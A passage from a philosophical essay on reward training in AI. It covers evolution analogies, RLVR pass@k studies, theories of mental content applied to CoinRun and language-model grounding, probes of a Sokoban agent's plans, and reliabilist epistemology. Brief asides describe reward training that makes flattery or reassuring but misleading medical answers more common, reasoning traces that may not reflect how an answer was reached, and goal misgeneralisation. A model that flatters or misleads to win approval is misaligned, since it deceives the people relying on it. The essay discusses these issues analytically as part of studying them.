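The proof, also given in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), substitutes $\pi^*$ into the objective to get $\beta\log Z - \beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when the divergence in the second term is zero, which happens only at $\pi = \pi^*$.

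Suppose the starting model gives a blunt answer 90% of the time and a polite one 10% of the time, and that blunt answers earn a reward of 0 and polite ones earn 1. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the best policy is polite 23% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.25$ it is polite 86% of the time. Without any penalty, it would be polite every time. Korbak and colleagues call this result distribution collapse. The best policy without a penalty would give only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

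The optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues conclude that such training is inference. In the doctor's calculation, however, the 90% is a fact about her test, and if she has it wrong, she will misjudge her patients' chances. The developer, by contrast, chooses $\beta$, and a different choice changes how far the policy moves from the starting model without making the policy mistaken about anything. The reward also doesn't have to track whether an answer is true. If human raters like flattery, applying the formula correctly makes flattery more common.

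The formula also describes an end point that training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in how reward rises during training.

### Whether gradient descent resembles evolution

Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, thinks people should compare AI training with evolution rather than human learning. Like evolution, and unlike human learning, training a network is slow, takes enormous amounts of data and can wipe out an old skill while adding a new one. He compares human learning instead with what a finished model picks up from the text in its prompt. He also supports the analogy between training and evolution mathematically, by noting that under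 a handful of assumptions, the expected change in any trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness. He does not claim that the analogy is perfect, and he mentions that language models already have more parameters than human DNA could account for.

Steven Byrnes rejects the analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). He instead compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained program, so engineers take the place of evolution. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) similarly notes that evolution shaped the brain's architecture and its ways of learning, whereas gradient descent is itself a way of learning that people chose.

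Byrnes and Buckman disagree less directly than they seem to. Byrnes is mainly forecasting who will design future learning algorithms, and he accepts that today's algorithms produce image classifiers that no person could have written. His forecast could be right even if Buckman's mathematical point holds.

That point, however, concerns an average. Individual mutations occur whether or not they help, and a large population moves towards higher fitness because the harmful ones die out. Gradient descent first calculates a direction that increases reward, then moves all the weights in that direction. Kronfeldner defines a variant as directed if it arises because it is useful. By that definition, changes to the weights are directed and mutations are not. One answer to CuriousApe11 therefore offers a different comparison, the bacterium *E. coli*. It swims fairly straight while conditions are good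 and tumbles in random directions when they are worse, so it gradually moves towards food. It approximates a gradient by trial and error, much as Campbell's paramecium finds a way round an obstacle.

Directed weight changes don't settle whether reward training is selection, because gradient descent serves both stages of a language model's training. In simplified form, the two updates to the weights $\theta$ are

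$$\text{text prediction: } \Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \qquad \text{reward training: } \Delta\theta = \eta\,[r(y) - v]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

Moving the parameters $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ makes the text $y$ more probable. In text prediction, $y$ is something a person has already written, and every text is treated as an example to match. In reward training, the model produces $y$ itself, and the update makes $y$ more probable if it scored above the average $v$ and less probable if it scored below.

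Text prediction is induction because it uses observed cases to estimate what comes next in similar cases. Reward training is a form of selective retention because it produces variants, tests them and keeps the result in the weights, although what the model has already learned guides the variants it produces. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) describes a distinction between "instructional" learning, which follows a gradient towards a known objective, and "selectional" learning, which filters candidates that already exist. Reward training does both, since it filters answers and then follows a gradient to adjust the weights.

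Many reward-trained systems also contain a part that learns by induction. AlphaGo Zero and TD-Gammon both estimate the chance of winning by generalising from the results of past games. When the reward comes from human ratings, a second model predicts those ratings by generalising from a sample of people's choices.

Selection by reward and induction were already closely related in Hume's work. In *Humean learning (how to learn)*, Barrett (2023) notes that Hume attributed predictions about the future to "custom", or habit, rather than to reason. Barrett understands custom as a kind of reinforcement, in which success strengthens a disposition to act. On his account, an agent can learn better methods of inference by simple reinforcement. That would make induction, as people practise it, partly a product of reward.

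### What reward training adds to a language model

The replicator equation never raises a share from zero, so reward training might seem able only to make existing abilities more frequent. Researchers have examined this mainly with problems whose answers a program can check. Their usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

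$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%.

Yue and colleagues started much of the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). According to the summary in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the trained model did better than the base model it started from when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when each had hundreds. The base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. This can happen if, for example, training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1% to zero. The average pass@1 then nearly triples, while the average pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, falls from 96% to 50%.

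Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their ProRL study. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argue that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model.

Limits on answer length have made base and trained models harder to compare, because base models tend to ramble and so have more of their answers cut off. In one comparison in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers and 12.2% of the trained model's. The researchers then raised the limit to about 32,000 and used 1,060 new competition problems. For two small models, one of them from ProRL, the base still slightly overtook the trained version. For two larger models, they found no reliable sign of a loss. Yue's pattern is therefore real but not universal, and longer training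 did not prevent it in ProRL's small model.

*What Outcome RL Buys* tries to separate new knowledge from better use of old knowledge. It counts a gain as new only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. This test can overcount new knowledge, because a model that solves a problem once in twenty attempts will still fail all eight about two thirds of the time. Even so, the study concludes that training rarely enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, and mostly helps it finish in time and answer reliably.

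The total number of problems a model can solve doesn't show which ones it gained or lost during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable. When the researchers restricted the updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks.

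Studies of what changes inside the network also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which answers the network gives but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and clearly active by the end, and presents them as evidence of new abilities. The two findings are compatible, because a network can keep its old way of representing errors while acquiring a few new features. A new feature doesn't prove a new ability, since the base model might have solved the same problems in another way.

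*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which a short opening cue, such as the word "Alright", recovered much of the gain from reward training in a model called Qwen3. The model evidently had most of the ability already and needed only a small cue to use it.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that there is no general answer to whether reward training creates abilities, because it depends on which solutions the base model can already reach. In its experiments with artificial tasks, reward training improved only models that sometimes produced a complete correct solution; mastering the separate steps was not enough. But after the researchers taught a model to combine the steps well enough to succeed occasionally, reward training produced large gains.

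If a solution needs two steps and the model gets each right once in a hundred times, it completes both once in ten thousand attempts and almost never earns a reward. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate for each step to one in two, the model completes both once in four attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise observes that standard training gets no signal from the problems that most need new reasoning, and it proposes ordering the problems to fix this.

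A base model's occasional success at a task is therefore limited evidence that it already had the ability. AlphaGo Zero began with random play, which has a tiny chance of producing a brilliant game, but nobody would say that it already knew how to play Go. Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed, and 256 is only a convenient number. For language models, most of the evidence suggests that text prediction supplied the abilities, and that reward training made their use more reliable and produced some new combinations of them on tasks where the base model could occasionally succeed. AlphaGo Zero did not start with abilities learned from human data, so reward training, with the help of search, had to build them from almost nothing.

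### Where the opacity comes from

Selection does not seem to be the reason trained networks can't explain what they know, because networks trained by induction are no easier to understand. A reward strengthens an answer without indicating why the answer was good. But text prediction involves no reward, and what it learns is also stored in billions of weights that can't be read as explanations. Byrnes calls image classifiers, which typically learn from labelled examples, "horrifically complicated". He attributes the complexity to the world they have to deal with, such as the shapes and colours of trucks.

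| | People can read what it keeps | People cannot readily read it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective retention | A maize recipe; a scientific theory that has survived its tests | The fruit tree's timing; TD-Gammon's weights |
| Induction | Word counts in a spam filter; averages of weather records | A text-predicting network; an image classifier |

Both rows have entries in both columns, so how a system learned can't by itself explain why nobody can read the result. The more likely cause is the form in which the system stores what it has learned. Training TD-Gammon's network to copy an expert's estimates for thousands of positions would be induction from examples, but the weights would be no easier to interpret.

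Reward training can also work on material that people can read. When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reward strengthens or weakens a whole written solution, whose steps a person can check. The lasting change is still in the weights, and the written steps may not be what produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that the reasoning affects the answer or clearly supports it. But this is a fault in what developers choose to reward, and they could also reward solutions whose steps are sound.

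Selection does make it harder to tell what training strengthened, because a single reward often covers hundreds of words and doesn't show which of them earned it. Better records can't fully solve this, since a developer can log every answer and its score, as nobody could for the tree's ancestors, and still not know which feature of the answers was strengthened.

The distinction tells us what a system's behaviour has been tested against, and so which mistakes to look for. A chatbot may repeat a false claim about a medicine because the claim was common in the text it learned to predict. It may also play down a side effect because raters preferred reassuring answers. A doctor checking its advice would need to compare the first answer with better sources and, for the second, ask what the raters were rewarding.

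## What a rewarded disposition is about

A person who knows that it is raining is in a state that is about the rain, and that state would be mistaken if the sky were clear. A fragile glass is disposed to break when it falls, but that disposition isn't about anything, and the breaking is neither correct nor incorrect. When a reward-trained system does badly, it may have got something wrong, or it may only have behaved in a way that earned no reward. It can get something wrong only if one of its internal states has *content*, meaning that the state is about something and can match it or fail to. We need to know what a state is about before we can ask whether it is true, and therefore before we can ask whether it is knowledge.

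The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and mistakes it for a cat. The simplest theory, that a state is about whatever causes it, can't explain this mistake. Because paper caused the state, the state would be about cats or paper, and the person would be right. The same would be true of anything else that triggered the state, so no error could ever occur. A better theory has to exclude some causes, and several philosophers have tried to do this by looking at the state's history.

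### How reward can give a signal a function

The American philosopher Fred Dretske developed such a theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). For example, a rat might be in a box where pressing a bar produces food only while a light is on.

1. *Indication.* The light puts the rat's brain into some internal state $R$. In Dretske's strict sense, $R$ indicates that the light is on if $P(\text{light on} \mid R) = 1$, as long as the surrounding conditions stay the same. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in the same way, but it would stop doing so if squirrels began to ring doorbells.
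2. *Recruitment.* At first, $R$ has no effect on whether the rat presses the bar. Presses in the light bring food and presses in the dark do not, so conditioning builds a connection from $R$ to pressing. The connection forms because $R$ indicates the light.
3. *Function.* $R$ now has the function of indicating the light, because that is what conditioning recruited it for.
4. *Error.* A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a diseased heart fails to pump. If something else later puts the rat into $R$ in the dark, $R$ misrepresents the light as on.

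Reward training can recruit a state in much the same way. Suppose a network chooses between pressing and waiting, and its probability of pressing, $\pi$, increases with $wx + b$. Here $x$ is 1 when a certain internal state is active and 0 otherwise, $w$ is the weight from that state to the action, and $b$ is a constant. With $a = 1$ for pressing and $a = 0$ for waiting, the update $\eta\,[r - v]\,\nabla_w \log \pi$ becomes

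$$\Delta w = \eta\,(r - v)(a - \pi)\,x.$$

When the state is inactive, $x$ is 0 and the weight doesn't change. When the state is active, the average change is

$$\eta\,\pi(1-\pi)\,[\,q(\text{press}) - q(\text{wait})\,],$$

where $q$ is the expected reward from each action. The state therefore gains control over pressing to the extent that pressing pays while the state is active.

Dretske saw a difficulty with his own theory. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets may then be misrepresenting where the low-oxygen sediment is, or their function may be only to indicate the local magnetic field, which they still do accurately.

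Dretske responded that a creature represents the more distant feature only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that feature. There would then be no fixed list of nearer signals that the creature's state could be about instead. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, which fixes the list. The list is also fixed for a network whose weights no longer change.

### Content from use and from feedback

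Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, explains a state's content by how the rest of the system uses it, rather than by what it reliably indicates. When a beaver splashes its tail, nearby beavers, the *consumers* of the signal, dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors survive only when there was danger, so on Millikan's theory the splash means danger. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same analysis to monkeys' alarm calls, whose truth conditions depend on how the monkeys that hear them behave. A signal can have this kind of content without being very reliable. Even if most splashes were false alarms, they would still mean danger, as long as the few real warnings explained why beavers kept diving.

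A counterintuitive consequence of Millikan's theory is that a state can be about something the creature cannot detect. Paul Pietroski imagines the kimu, colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that red things cause. They enjoy this state and climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to take them away from predators called snorf, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way, even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of it and would follow a red flag into a crowd of them. Millikan accepts this result. She replies that the property a state represents need not be the property that causes it, since a tortoise can recognise food although nutritional value is invisible.

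Nicholas Shea's 2018 account of representation treats learning from feedback as equal to natural selection. He begins with an outcome that a system brings about from many starting points and under varying conditions, and that evolution or feedback has stabilised. A state represents whatever it has to correlate with to explain how the system achieves that outcome. Suppose reward training has made a robot good at reaching its charger from anywhere in a building. If one internal state varies with the distance to the charger, and the robot succeeds because its movements depend on that state, the state represents the distance.

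### Fodor's objection

Jerry Fodor, who devised a theory of this type and later rejected it, argued that a history of selection can't settle what a state is about. His example is a frog that flicks its tongue at passing flies. For simplicity, he assumes that in the frog's habitat all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, moving things. His argument runs as follows.

1. A state is about the feature that selection or training recruited it to detect.
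2. During that process, two features $F$ and $G$ always occurred together.
3. Any response that paid off in the presence of $F$ therefore paid off equally often in the presence of $G$.
4. So the history of payoffs does not favour $F$ over $G$.
5. But a state about $F$ would be mistaken in different cases from a state about $G$.
6. So the history of payoffs does not determine what the state is about, or when it is mistaken.

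Suppose someone flicks a pellet past a frog, and the frog snaps at it. If the frog's visual state is about flies, the frog has made a mistake. If it is about small, dark, moving things, the state is accurate and the frog is only unlucky.

Fodor's critics usually reject the fourth step, because two features can occur together without both causing the payoff. Hearts pump blood and also thump, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so evolution selected hearts for pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this reply does not fully settle the frog's case. The frog got fed because the flies were nutritious, but it caught them by detecting something small, dark and moving, so both features helped cause its success.

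The philosopher Karen Neander resolves the ambiguity by asking what the visual system can respond to. A frog's eyes and brain are not sensitive to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected them for that sensitivity. On her view, the state is about something small, dark and moving, and a frog that snaps at a pellet sees it correctly. A frog can still make mistakes, as when one with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand. On Millikan's theory the state is about food, so the frog is mistaken about the pellet. Neander's answer is more useful for predicting what a frog will snap at, while Millikan's explains why frogs have the reflex.

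### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes experiments in which reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but often missed the coin and ran on to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent's skill carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

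Fodor's second premise was true of this training by design. If a network has one signal for the wall and another for the coin, and the two signals are equal at every moment of training, the update formula changes both weights by the same amount. But one signal may be stronger than the other. Suppose the wall's signal has a strength of 1 and the coin's, because the coin is small, has a strength of 0.1, and both weights start at zero. The wall's weight will grow to ten times the coin's, and because its signal is also ten times stronger, the wall will have a hundred times as much influence on the decision. Rewards that fit both goals equally well can therefore produce an agent that almost ignores one of them. This is a toy calculation, and the real agent may have ignored the coin for another reason.

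The philosophers' theories also have different implications for the agent. The coin produced every reward, so on a theory like Millikan's, the states that guide the agent could be about the coin's location, in which case the agent is mistaken when it runs past the coin. If those states respond only to the wall, then on Neander's approach they are about the wall, and the agent has found what it was looking for. Calling the behaviour "goal misgeneralisation" doesn't settle which is right, because that description is relative to what the agent's designers wanted.

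### Testing cases that never came up

Moving the coin is a counterfactual test, because it separates two features that training kept together. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication with the same result, in which the agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level and went to the end. But when the researchers scattered the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Fodor's premise was no longer true of the training, because reaching the coin and reaching the wall were now different achievements, even though the coin was never far from the wall.

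Another approach keeps the original rewards and changes how the agent learns. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, with no information about rewards there, and reports that it correctly pursued the coin. The rewards it had received still fitted both goals, so the design of the learning algorithm or the new levels themselves must have led it to favour the coin.

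A test can distinguish only between features that someone has thought to separate. An agent that runs past the coin may be heading for the wall at the end of the level, or it may simply move right until something stops it. To find out which, an experimenter would have to build a level whose end is not to the right. Other explanations will always be possible, though most are far-fetched.

Inspecting the mechanism can narrow down which feature the disposition is about. If researchers find an internal state that varies with the position of the wall, and changing that state changes where the agent goes, they have reason to think the wall guides the agent. This also answers Fodor's objection when the features differ in what they can cause, because a mechanism can respond to one without responding to the other. He pointed out that some features can't occur without each other, such as having three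 sides and having three angles in a closed figure with straight edges. One reply is that two features with all the same causal powers are one feature under two descriptions.

### Whether a language model's states are about the world

A language model learns from text, which raises the worry that its states can only be about words. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry with two castaways on neighbouring islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and replies itself. Its messages about coconuts may look sensible, but it has never come across a coconut, and any meaning seems to come from the castaways who read them.

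Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training can nevertheless connect a language model's internal states to the world. Following theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, they require that a state carry information about something in the world and that it have a history of learning or selection that gives it the function of carrying that information.

They think that text can meet the requirement for information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts are still about it because they learned the word from others whose knowledge ultimately comes from uranium itself. The people who wrote the training text described the world they lived in, so a language model can be connected to that world in the same way.

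Training a model to predict the next word gives its states a function, but success at prediction depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to training with human ratings. If raters prefer truthful answers, whether an answer earns a reward depends partly on the facts. Training strengthens states that help the model answer accurately, and these states acquire the function of carrying the relevant information. When one of them later contributes to a false answer, it misrepresents the world.

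By the same reasoning, a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient. A language model can break down a request for an apple into steps that a robot carries out. But if the robot's successes and failures never change the model's weights, the body does nothing to connect the model's states with apples. Predicting text may sometimes be enough without a body. A network trained only on written records of Othello games forms an internal representation of the board, which helps it predict legal moves.

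In response to a later blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also tune the controller of an industrial machine until its internal states guide successful behaviour, so if that were enough for content, the controller would have content too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they deny that content requires a mind or any understanding. Neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding establishes that a state can be mistaken about the world, which knowledge requires, though knowledge may require much more.

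*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) rejects the starting point. On this view, an organism is grounded because it encounters the world as something that matters to it, and even simple minds can do this without representations. A language model has nothing at stake, so it would not be grounded however it was trained. But this changes what "grounding" means and leaves open whether the model has states that can be accurate or inaccurate.

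Fodor's objection is harder to dismiss. Raters reward answers that they believe, so in training, the answers that are true are usually also the ones that seem true to raters. A state that helps produce accurate answers may have been reinforced because it helped produce convincing ones. As with the coin, telling which would require cases where an answer is true or convincing but not both, such as a false answer that raters find plausible.

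### Habit and action guided by an outcome

Dretske's rat has a state about the light, but it need not have one about the food. Psychologists call its pressing a *habit* if the light triggers it directly. They call it *goal-directed* if the rat presses because it represents food as the result and wants the food. The difference is easiest to see in how each kind of behaviour selects an action $a$ in a situation $s$:

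$$\text{habit: choose the } a \text{ with the highest stored strength } h(s,a)$$

$$\text{goal-directed: choose the } a \text{ with the highest } \sum_o P(o \mid s,a)\,u(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid s,a)$ is how likely the animal thinks outcome $o$ is, and $u(o)$ is how much it values that outcome. If $u$ changes, the result of the second calculation changes immediately, but the stored strength $h$ changes only with further training.

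To tell them apart, psychologists first train the rat to press a bar for a particular food. Then, away from the bar, they make that food unattractive, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats some. They then put the rat back with the bar and count its presses, delivering no food so that the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty. If the rat presses less from the start, it must be combining what it learned about the bar with what it learned about the food, whereas if it carries on pressing, it is acting from habit.

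For the same test to be fair to an AI system, the system needs some source of information about the new value other than more reward training on the same task. The rat found out by eating, but if a programmer made CoinRun's coin worthless after training, the agent would have no way of finding out. Its weights would be the same, so it would behave exactly as before. AlphaGo Zero shows how the two kinds of control can coexist. If someone changed its search to treat losses as wins, the search would begin to favour different moves at once, but the network's own move probabilities would stay the same until someone retrained it.

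Researchers can also keep the outcome's value fixed and change the obstacles to reaching it. Ward (2026) argues that a state that directs behaviour counts as a representation if it helps explain how a system reaches an outcome under varying conditions. The state must contribute to that outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour. A system that pursues the same outcome by running, climbing or waiting is a better candidate for having such a representation than one with a single fixed response.

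A habit can still involve representational content. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* distinguishes cases in which information helps explain behaviour from cases in which it is present but does not. The rat might press because its internal state carries information about the light, even if it presses regardless of what the food is worth.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network trained by reward to play it on an 8×8 board with four boxes. The network was *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the results of its actions. It could still have learned either to plan or to follow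 a large collection of habits that looked like planning.

Bush and colleagues required that a planner form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by the resulting plans when it acts. For every square of the board, they looked for information about the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never".

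They searched for this information with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. The network stores 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. A probe multiplies these numbers, $g$, by a set of weights $w_k$ to get a score for each possible answer $k$:

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g.$$

With five answers, a probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Because "never" was correct for most squares, they used a measure that gives each answer equal weight. The probes predicted the agent's future moves and pushes far better than similar probes given only the board.

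Together, the predictions for all the squares formed paths from boxes to targets, and Bush and colleagues could watch these paths change as the network calculated. In one example, the agent started with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. It extended several paths at once, some forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets. Nobody had programmed this method, which resembles a known search technique.

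A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the most important evidence comes from changing the network's internal states. When the researchers altered the internal representation of a plan, they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different one. This is good evidence that the plans guide the agent's behaviour, and scores alone could not have provided it. The plans also appeared at the stage of training when the agent began to benefit from extra time to calculate.

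These states can be wrong in a definite way. Some of the plans lacked a necessary push, so following them exactly would have left a box short of its target. Altering the agent's plan can steer it, but doesn't change what the outcome is worth. The agent represents routes that take boxes to targets, and it can replace a bad route with a better one. Its only input is the board, so there is no way to signal to it that filling the targets is no longer worthwhile, and without retraining it would keep planning how to fill them.

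## Whether a disposition without reasons counts as knowledge

The Sokoban agent's plans and TD-Gammon's estimates that one move is better than another can be right or wrong, so they are candidates for knowledge. But being right isn't enough, because a lucky guess can also be right. Many philosophers have held that the knower also needs reasons. If they are correct, a system without reasons has no knowledge, however well it plays. There is also an argument that such a system can still have knowledge.

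1. Knowledge doesn't require reasons that the knower can give.
2. A true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually yields truth.
3. Reward training sometimes produces such a process.
4. Some reward-trained systems have internal states that are enough like beliefs to count as knowledge.
5. So some reward-trained systems have knowledge for which they can give no reasons.

The first two premises apply to people as much as to machines. The other two depend on how a system works and what its training rewarded.

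### Knowing without being able to say why

Philosophers traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. On this analysis, a traveller knows that her train leaves at nine if it does leave at nine, she believes that it does, and she has a justification, such as having read the timetable. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that these conditions aren't quite enough. Bertrand Russell had already described a case that shows this, in which someone looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and justified, but few people would say that she knows what time it is.

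The more important dispute for AI is about what justification consists of. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer. As Otsuka (2021) explains in *Why does statistics matter to philosophy?*, the believer has to grasp the evidence and derive the belief from it by suitable reasoning. In his example, someone claims to know that the capital of Yamatai, an ancient Japanese kingdom, was in Kyushu. We would expect this person to have better evidence than an article in an occult magazine. But good evidence seems to need support of its own, and so does that support. Some internalists end the regress with beliefs that need no further support, such as a person's belief that she is seeing a black dot.

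Internalism can seem too demanding. Most adults know that whales are mammals, but few remember how they learned it. A two-year-old knows that her mother is in the room but can't argue for it, and people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex often can't say how they do it. An internalist can answer that the adult clearly remembers the fact and the child can see her mother, and that these are reasons even if nobody puts them into words. That answer is fair, but it separates having a reason from being able to give one, so even many internalists can accept the first premise. They would ask whether a machine has anything comparable to the child's view of her mother.

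Reliabilists don't require the believer to have reasons at all. In the standard version, which goes back to Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) and which Lin (2024) sets out in *Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning*, a belief is justified if and only if the method that produced it is in fact highly reliable. The usual measure is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{true beliefs the method produces}}{\text{all beliefs the method produces}}.$$

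Eyesight in good light is much more reliable than wishful thinking. According to reliabilism, someone with good eyesight can know what she sees without knowing anything about optics or having considered whether her eyes are reliable. Reliabilism is a form of *externalism* because reliability depends on how the world is and not only on what the believer can tell.

### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour attacked this view in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) with the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the president is in New York. But Norman can't identify any source for the belief, so BonJour considers him irrational to hold it and denies that it is knowledge.

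Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp, from *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), is even closer to a trained machine. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He accepts these thoughts without wondering about their source. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know the temperature.

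Goldman answers that a reliable process isn't enough if the believer ignores evidence against the belief. An ordinary adult has plenty of grounds for doubting that he is clairvoyant, so Norman should distrust his hunch. BonJour can insist that Norman has no such grounds, although it's hard to imagine an adult who doesn't. A Go program satisfies Goldman's extra condition, perhaps too easily, because it has no information about its own trustworthiness to ignore.

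Another reply appeals to the origin of the ability. Jack Lyons argued in *Perception and Basic Beliefs* (2009) that the systems whose outputs we may trust without argument develop through learning together with inborn constraints. Truetemp's device did not develop this way. Suppose a farmer has spent forty years guessing the temperature and then checking a thermometer, and can now feel that it is about twenty degrees. Most people would say that he knows, even if he can't describe what he feels. Reward training resembles the farmer's history more than Truetemp's, because the designers of AlphaGo Zero could not have told it which corner sequences were good, whereas the surgeon already had the means to make the device accurate.

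People's verdicts on Truetemp are also unstable. In *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2008), Swain, Alexander and Weinberg report that students were more willing to say Truetemp knows the temperature just after reading a clear case of someone who doesn't know something, and less willing just after reading a clear case of knowledge. If the order of the stories can shift people's answers, those answers are weak evidence against reliabilism.

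The cases still show that Norman has no way to tell whether he should trust his next hunch. He could get one by recording his hunches and checking them against the newspapers. After two hundred correct hunches and no mistakes, he would have a good inductive reason to believe the next one, even without knowing how he does it. Anyone else who read his notebook would have the same reason. Backgammon players had this kind of reason to trust TD-Gammon, because they could test its choices by rollouts, while the program had no record of its own success.

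Ernest Sosa's distinction between two kinds of knowledge accommodates both sides. He wrote in 1985 that *animal knowledge* consists of judgements that respond directly to the facts, for instance through perception or memory, with little or no reflection. *Reflective knowledge* also requires understanding how the fact fits into a wider whole, which includes one's own belief and how it came about. Sosa later explained animal knowledge with the example of an archer. Her shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows skill, and *apt* if it hits because of her skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back onto the target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Animal knowledge is apt belief, which is true because of the believer's competence.

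On this distinction, Norman may well have animal knowledge of where the president is, but he has no reflective knowledge of it. The horse classifier that responded to watermarks has neither kind, because its correct answers did not come from an ability to recognise horses.

### Reward is not truth

A reliable process yields truth, but reward training selects for a high score. Alvin Plantinga used a similar gap to argue that natural selection gives us no reason to trust our own minds. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he imagines a prehistoric man who meets a tiger. The man wants to be eaten but thinks this tiger is unlikely to eat him, so he runs off to look for a better prospect. He survives despite his absurd beliefs and desires. Natural selection acts only on behavior, so it favors him as much as a man who runs because he knows the tiger is dangerous.

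Plantinga later illustrated the consequence with a calculation. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true, the probability that at least three quarters of them are true is

$$\sum_{k=750}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}\,2^{-1000} < 10^{-58}.$$

He concludes that anyone who thinks evolution produced our minds without God's guidance has a reason to distrust all of their beliefs, including that one.

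The weak point is the assumption of independence. The man's false belief saved him only because an equally strange desire happened to cancel it out. If he came to a flooded river the next day, or had to find food for a child, he would need a new pair of errors that cancelled out. A true belief about where the tiger is would help him whether he wanted to escape it, hunt it or warn someone else. Success therefore depends more on truth when the same beliefs have to serve many purposes in changing conditions.

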